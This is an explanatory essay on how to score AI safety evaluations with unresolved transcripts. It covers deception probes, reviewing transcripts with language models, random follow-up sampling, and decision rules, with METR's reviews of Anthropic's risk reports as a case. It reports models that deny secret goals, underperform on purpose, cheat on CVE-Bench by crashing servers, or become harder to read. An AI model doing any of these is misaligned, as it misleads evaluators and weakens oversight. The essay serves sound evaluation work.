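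These filters are reasonable for testing whether a probe can detect lies at all, since wrong labels would make the result less clear. But the 98% covers only clear cases, so it has the same weakness as the error rate of a judge that skips uncertain items. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers and 300 of them fall in the middle. A detector that is correct on 98% of the clear answers and 60% of the others is correct on 86.6% overall. The 40 unresolved transcripts probably resemble the answers in the middle.

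Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to have a secret goal and deny it, so that the right label was supposedly known in advance. For one of these, which secretly underperforms at mathematics, the probe scored 63%, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label was wrong, because the model may not have believed it had the goal. When they put an example of its underperformance into the conversation, the score rose to 93%. Their explanation is plausible, but the probe could also have missed the lie the first time. Deciding between the two explanations requires knowing what the model believed, which the label was supposed to show.

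Another of their models poses a problem for any method that measures belief in one setting and applies the result in another. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials when the model's instructions described a business customer, but only 2% when they described a customer on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in its free-tier role the model may, in a sense, believe the denial. If so, a belief measured in a neutral conversation might not be one the model holds in the test.

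### Reviewing transcripts after the run

After the test, the evaluator has to rely on the transcripts. These can resolve many items because, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes, an agent's written reasoning often shows its intentions before it acts on them.

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's old evaluation transcripts for cheating. There were too many to read by hand, so they used language models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each reviewer gets the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The reviewer returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the messages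 that a person should look at. CAISI averages the reviewers' confidence scores and reports a detection if the average is at least 5.

CVE-Bench asks models to exploit a particular known security flaw. In at least 4.8% of the transcripts, the model succeeded by cheating. It crashed the target server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack instead of using the flaw. On two other benchmarks, the figure for each kind of cheating was 0.3% or lower.

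CAISI started with reviewers that flagged far too much, such as every use of internet search, and had people remove the false alarms, because it is easier to discard a false alarm than to notice something no reviewer flagged. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends looking closely at transcripts on which the reviewers disagree, because disagreement often exposes an unclear rule. Evaluators need the separate scores to find these transcripts. Scores of 10, 4 and 1 have the same average as 5, 5 and 5, but they are a much better reason to read the transcript. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) compared three models as reviewers and found that the choice of reviewer also matters.

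CAISI caused some of the ambiguity itself. Its instructions for CVE-Bench forbade models to use anything beyond the material provided, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. A model that did so broke the written rule but not the intended one. CAISI rewrote the instructions to allow the source code and forbid looking up the exploit, and its reviewers then raised fewer false alarms. Rewriting instructions is one of the few ways to reduce the number of *indeterminate* items, but it works only for future runs, because applying the new rule to old transcripts would mean judging models by instructions they never received.

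Reading transcripts can also show why a model failed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, describes a hacking test with surprisingly low scores. In some transcripts, the agent had declined to take key steps, calling them "too dangerous". Those failures were refusals, so they are weak evidence about its ability. A search for words like "sorry" found only a few of the refusals because models refuse in many ways.

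Dubois and colleagues suggest reading transcripts at random or picking ones that look informative, such as near-misses and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Picking informative transcripts is good for discovering problems, but the evaluator needs a random sample to estimate how many of the 40 unresolved transcripts are deceptive.

### Following up a random sample

Hansen and Hurwitz (1946) considered a cheap postal questionnaire that many people don't return. They proposed interviewing a random sample of those people in person. Because the sample is random, its answers can represent everyone who didn't reply. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, 2018) describes plans to use the same idea in the 2017 US Economic Census.

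Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that the interviewers would get an answer from everyone in the sample. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) by using worst-case bounds for the people who still didn't answer.

Assume again that all 40 unresolved transcripts have a true answer. The evaluator draws 20 of them at random and studies each one closely, running new experiments where necessary. Of the 20, 4 prove deceptive, 12 prove honest and 4 stay unresolved. So between 4 and 8 of the 20 (20% to 40%) are deceptive. If the same range holds for all 40, then between 8 and 16 of them are deceptive, and adding the 10 already known gives 18 to 26 out of 200.

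| What the evaluator relies on | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original 160 verdicts | 10 / 200 = 5% | 50 / 200 = 25% |
| The 16 new verdicts as well, but not the random draw | 14 / 200 = 7% | 38 / 200 = 19% |
| The 16 new verdicts and the random draw | 18 / 200 = 9% | 26 / 200 = 13% |

The last row does not allow for sampling error. Another draw of 20 might have contained more or fewer deceptive transcripts, and allowing for this widens the range to about 7% to 15.6%. If the 200 scenarios are a sample from a larger set, Coppock and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of 5.0% to 17.8%, compared with 2.5% to 30.0% before the follow-up. Following up 20 transcripts narrowed the interval by more than half, though it still includes the 10% limit.

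If *r* is the share of items resolved at first and *r*₂ the share of the followed-up items that get a verdict, the width of the range before sampling error is

(1 − *r*)(1 − *r*₂),

which here is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points. The number of transcripts in the draw doesn't appear in this formula. Following up all 40 with the same success rate would remove the luck of the draw and still leave a gap of 4 points. Resolving the last 4 of the 20 would close the gap. Extra effort may therefore be better spent on the stubborn transcripts than on a larger draw.

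Coppock and colleagues tried the method in a survey experiment that asked people how politically divided they think the electorate is, on a scale from 0 to 6. Of 1,980 people, 536 didn't complete the second survey, so the worst-case range for the effect of reading a news article was 3.25 points wide. The researchers then offered more money to 100 of the 536, chosen at random, and 72 answered. This narrowed the range to 0.91 points, although it still included zero.

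### Why the draw must be random

People who follow up missing answers tend to choose the cases that look easiest to get, which Thompson and colleagues call "quick wins". Suppose 12 of the 40 unresolved transcripts are deceptive, making the true rate 11% (22/200). The evaluator resolves the 20 that look easiest and finds only 2 deceptive ones, because the better lies are in the other 20. Treating the resolved 20 as typical gives 4 deceptive transcripts among the 40 and an overall rate of 7%, so the model wrongly passes. Picking the 20 most suspicious transcripts would tend to make the estimated rate too high.

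Replacing a difficult transcript in the sample with an easier one does the same damage and is harder to notice. The difficult transcript has to stay in the calculation as unresolved. A similar problem arises when a verdict turns up by chance on a transcript outside the sample. Thompson and colleagues explain that an unbiased estimate would leave out such late answers, because the sample already represents them, but survey managers hate to waste data. They count the late answers, accept some bias, and try to keep it small by drawing the sample late.

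A random draw can give some transcripts a higher chance of selection than others. The evaluator could study all of the 10 most worrying transcripts and a random 10 of the other 30, counting each of the randomly chosen ones three times. But every transcript needs some chance of selection, a condition that *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) spells out for medical records. If the evaluator leaves out the very long transcripts, the follow-up can't show anything about them.

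The same paper argues that the method is easiest to justify when the second look differs from the first, such as a telephone call to follow up on a gap in an electronic record. Running the same judge on the same transcript again is unlikely to help much. Asking the model about the figure in a neutral conversation, or replaying the scenario with one detail changed, provides new evidence.

However, a different method can also apply a different standard. Coppock and colleagues must assume that an item would get the same verdict in either round. If close study reveals lies that an ordinary reading misses, some of the 150 transcripts already marked honest may be deceptive too, which would make the range of 9% to 13% too low. The evaluator could check by including some of those 150 among the transcripts for close study, without telling the reviewers which they are.

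### Follow-up and indeterminate items

These methods work only when there is a fact to find, so they can't help with the 15 indeterminate transcripts in the version of the test where only 25 of the 40 are hidden. A random draw of 20 from the 40 would contain 7.5 of those 15 on average.

If a follow-up leaves only 4 of the 20 unresolved, the evaluator should be suspicious, because the chance of drawing 4 or fewer indeterminate transcripts is about 2%. More likely, reviewers who had spent days on a transcript felt obliged to reach a verdict, or the evaluator had misclassified some of the 15. To guard against forced verdicts, the evaluator can offer reviewers the "could be either" option again and ask them to name the evidence that decided each verdict. If two reviewers cite the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts, more investigation probably won't help, and the evaluator should rewrite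 the scenario or the definition of deception before the next test.

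## Making a decision and reporting the result

Even after a careful follow-up, the range of possible scores may include the pass mark. The evaluator can decline to call the test a pass or a fail, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

To compare ways of deciding, we return to the original results of the deception test, which had 10 deceptive transcripts, 150 honest ones and 40 unresolved. We assume that all 40 have a true answer, so the true rate is between 5% and 25%. The limit is 10%. We also assume that releasing the model does one unit of harm for each percentage point of its true deception rate, while holding it back loses 10 units of benefit. Releasing it is then the better choice only if the rate is below 10%.

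### Acting on the best estimate

The simplest rule is to choose one estimate and act as if it were true.

| Estimate of the deception rate | Cost of passing | Cost of failing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25%, leaving out the unresolved transcripts | 6.25 | 10 | Pass |
| 8%, adjusting for transcript length | 8 | 10 | Pass |
| 9.3%, correcting a judge's verdicts | 9.3 | 10 | Pass |
| 15%, the middle of the range | 15 | 10 | Fail |

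This rule works well if the evaluator has believable probabilities for the missing verdicts. In the earlier example, where experts gave equal weight to four possible gaps between the resolved and unresolved transcripts, the average rate was 9.4%. Passing the model therefore leads to an average loss of 9.4 units, compared with 10 for failing it, so passing is the better choice.

That conclusion depends on harm rising in proportion to the rate. If each point above 10% did twice as much harm, the expected loss from passing the model would be 10.1 units, and the evaluator should fail it. The conclusion also depends on the experts' probabilities, which the 160 verdicts can't confirm. An evaluator who uses 6.25% only because the software reported it hasn't considered those probabilities.

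### Requiring the worst case to pass

A more cautious evaluator looks at the highest cost that each decision could have.

| Decision | Cost if the rate is 5% | Cost if the rate is 25% | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Fail | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Failing the model has a less severe worst case than passing it, so the model fails. Deciding by the worst case makes most sense when a wrong release could do permanent damage and a wrong refusal would only cause a delay.

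The weakness of this decision rule is that it uses only the upper end of the range. A model whose rate is between 5% and 10.1% fails, just like one whose rate could be anything up to 100%. The evaluator can also change the result by assuming a maximum rate for the unresolved transcripts.

An evaluator who applies the rule before the test may have no reason to use the results. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that in a broad class of problems where even unlimited data would leave the better policy uncertain, a decision-maker who cares only about the worst case can do no better than ignore all the data. In the deception test, failing every model always costs 10 units. Any procedure that sometimes passes a model could, with an unlucky sample of scenarios, pass one with a deception rate above 10%, and its average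 cost for such a model would exceed 10 units. An evaluator who wants only the best guarantee in advance therefore gains nothing from the test and would save money by not running it.

### Minimising the largest regret

Under the third rule, the evaluator compares each decision with the one they would have made if they had known the true rate. The extra loss is called *regret*, an idea that *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) credits to Savage (1951). The evaluator chooses the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest.

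| Decision | Regret if the rate is 5% | Regret if the rate is 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Fail | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Release to a quarter of users | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

If the only choices are pass and fail, the model fails again under the minimax regret rule. But this rule also counts the benefits lost by failing a good model, so it can pass a model that the worst-case rule fails. Suppose the evaluator accepts that the odds of deception are between 1 and 10 times as high among the unresolved transcripts as among the resolved ones, which puts the overall rate between 6.25% and 13%. The largest regret is then 3 units for passing and 3.75 for failing, so the model passes. With these losses, the rule passes a model whenever the midpoint of the range for its deception rate is below 10%.

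In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski used maximum regret to assess rules for choosing medical treatments from incomplete data. By that standard, acting on the 6.25% estimate does badly here, because the loss could be 15 units greater than under the right decision.

The last row of the table is based on another of Manski's results. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) considers a planner who must choose between two treatments when some patients' outcomes are missing. To minimise the largest regret, the planner should give everyone the same treatment only if it would be better whatever the missing outcomes were. Otherwise, the planner should give each treatment to some of the patients. The equivalent here is to release the model to a share *s* of users. The regret is 15*s* if the rate is 25% and 5(1 − *s*) if it is 5%. The larger of the two is smallest when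 they are equal, which happens when *s* is a quarter.

A partial release is sensible when harm grows with the number of users, as it does when a model gives people false figures. It offers much less protection if a single copy could cause a catastrophe, and a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Some decisions can't be divided. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the data leave enough doubt, every rule of this kind sometimes picks the policy at random. They identify the rule that randomizes least often, but a regulator would still struggle to defend a decision made partly at random.

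Another objection is that the largest regret, 15 units, comes from the extreme case in which all 40 unresolved transcripts are deceptive. The rule also requires someone to put numbers on the harm and the lost benefits, although the other two rules depend on the same judgement, which is implicit in their 10% limit.

### A second model with fewer gaps

Suppose that a second model takes the same test and produces 15 deceptive transcripts, 181 honest ones and 4 unresolved.

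| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with unresolved transcripts left out | 10 / 160 = 6.25% | 15 / 196 = 7.65% |
| Lowest possible rate | 10 / 200 = 5% | 15 / 200 = 7.5% |
| Highest possible rate | 50 / 200 = 25% | 19 / 200 = 9.5% |
| Acting on the rate in the first row | Pass | Pass |
| Requiring the worst case to pass | Fail | Pass |
| Smallest largest regret, pass or fail only | Fail | Pass |

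Excluding unresolved transcripts makes the second model look more deceptive, yet it is the only one whose rate is certain to be below 10%. The first model deceives less often than the second if fewer than 5 of its 40 unresolved transcripts are deceptive, and more often if more than 9 are. From 5 to 9, the answer can also depend on the second model's 4 unresolved transcripts. A buyer choosing between the models therefore can't rank them by honesty, but a regulator who only needs a rate below 10% can accept the second.

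The second model's pass also applies only to these 200 scenarios. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. It summarises NIST AI 800-3, which found that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. If the 200 scenarios are a sample from a larger population, the upper 95% limit for the second model's rate is about 13%, above the pass mark. With the same proportions, the evaluator would need about 9,300 scenarios to bring that limit below 10%.

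### Who gains from an unresolved transcript

Excluding unresolved transcripts gives developers a reason to make their models harder to read. Suppose a change in training stops the second model from writing down its plans, so 8 of its 15 deceptive transcripts become unresolved. The model deceives users as often as before, but its score under exclusion falls from 7.65% to 7/188, or 3.7%. This can happen without the developer intending it, because a company that trains several versions and keeps the one with the lowest score will tend to favour versions whose deception is hard to recognise.

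The worst-case rule removes that reward. The second model would now have 7 deceptive transcripts and 12 unresolved ones, so its highest possible rate would still be 19/200, or 9.5%.

But worst-case scoring can fail a model because the evaluator's equipment failed. If a dropped connection lost the verdict on one of the second model's honest transcripts, that model's highest possible rate would rise to 20/200, which is exactly 10%, and it would fail. An evaluator with a poor judge or too little time would fail many honest models this way. An evaluator who wanted to please the developer would be tempted to mark doubtful transcripts as honest.

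It therefore seems fairest to let the cause of each missing verdict determine who bears the consequences. If the evaluator's software failed, the evaluator should score the transcript again. If the developer withheld the model's written reasoning, counting the transcript against the model is reasonable, because the developer could have supplied the evidence. Transcripts that neither side can resolve are harder. For a model that could do serious harm, there is a good argument for making the developer bear the consequences, since the developer, unlike the people at risk, can change the model.

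Even that rule could lead a developer to train its model to produce transcripts that merely look honest. Similarly, Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks.

### METR's conclusions about Anthropic's models

METR had to weigh a broader kind of incomplete evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called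 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

So METR acted on its best estimate and said that the evidence could not rule out a worse case. This is more useful than a verdict of "low" alone, because readers can see when the conclusion would stop holding. If the next model is much more capable, the main reason for calling the risk low no longer applies, even if its alignment tests give the same results. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so a reassuring result is weak evidence, by the earlier reasoning about likelihood ratios.

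Anthropic concluded that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely", based on four supporting claims that were each worded only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several independent reasons can justify more confidence than any one of them. But if a model can recognise tests, more than one of the four claims could be weakened at once, and "very unlikely" would then be too strong.

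METR's conclusion about automated research was closer to a range that includes a threshold. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR could therefore reach a conclusion about the risk without settling whether the models had crossed the threshold. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had become less confident about automated research because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

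An earlier dispute shows how a report can fail to mention a missing answer. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people initially chose an answer other than "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted those five again, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

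One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which anticipated a correction by Anthropic, gave the accurate wording: fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

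One answer in 16 made little difference to the result. The wording of the options mattered more, because someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% would both have chosen "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%". Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers suggested higher risk, so anyone who had underestimated the model was not asked to reconsider. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

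### What a report should contain

Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, and that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that outsiders can check. For a single evaluation, a short table would give outsiders much of what they need. The following table describes the first model.

| What to report | Entry for the deception test |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of these 200 scenarios in which the model deceives the user |
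| Treatment fixed in advance | Worst-case bounds, with a pass only if the upper end is below 10% |
| Counts by cause | 10 deceptive, 150 honest, 40 that don't show what the model knew, no scoring failures, no indeterminate items |
| Coverage | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| Range | 5% to 25% for these scenarios, or 2.5% to 30.0% for similar ones with 95% confidence |
| Tipping point | 10 deceptive transcripts among the 40, or five times the odds among the resolved ones |
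| Changes to the rule | None |

An evaluator who decides how to treat unresolved items before seeing any results will still run into unexpected problems, because nobody can list every way a model might cheat or a judge might fail. The plan can include a default for these problems, such as treating any affected item as unresolved and including it in the range.

If the evaluator later changes the rule, the report should give the reason, the date and the result under both versions. METR did something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol, giving three estimates under different treatments of cheating. The report should also include any changes to a pass mark. Anthropic's August report, for instance, has a section on its updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons.

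A report can say what is missing even when some evidence has to stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers move faster. It also lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check how METR chose between them without seeing it.

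### What official guidance covers

Official guidance supports several of these entries but doesn't yet explain how to score an unresolved item. In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests with a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which doesn't mention items without a verdict but says that guidelines for other kinds of evaluation will follow. In the later AI 800-3, NIST asks evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions, which is more directly useful for the first row of the table.

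In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. *Best Practice* recommends defining in advance what is being measured, keeping full logs, reporting uncertainty, comparing a judge's verdicts with people's on a representative sample, and reporting any remarks by the model about being tested. It also recommends sorting failures such as refusals and formatting errors into categories, which would provide most of the counts by cause. It suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk but does not explain how to calculate them when verdicts are missing.

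The network's guidance mostly covers capability tests. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't cover the deception test. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, including what to do when a range contains the pass mark. An evaluator who applied it to the deception test could report a rate of 6.25%, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 10%, without mentioning the 40 unresolved transcripts.
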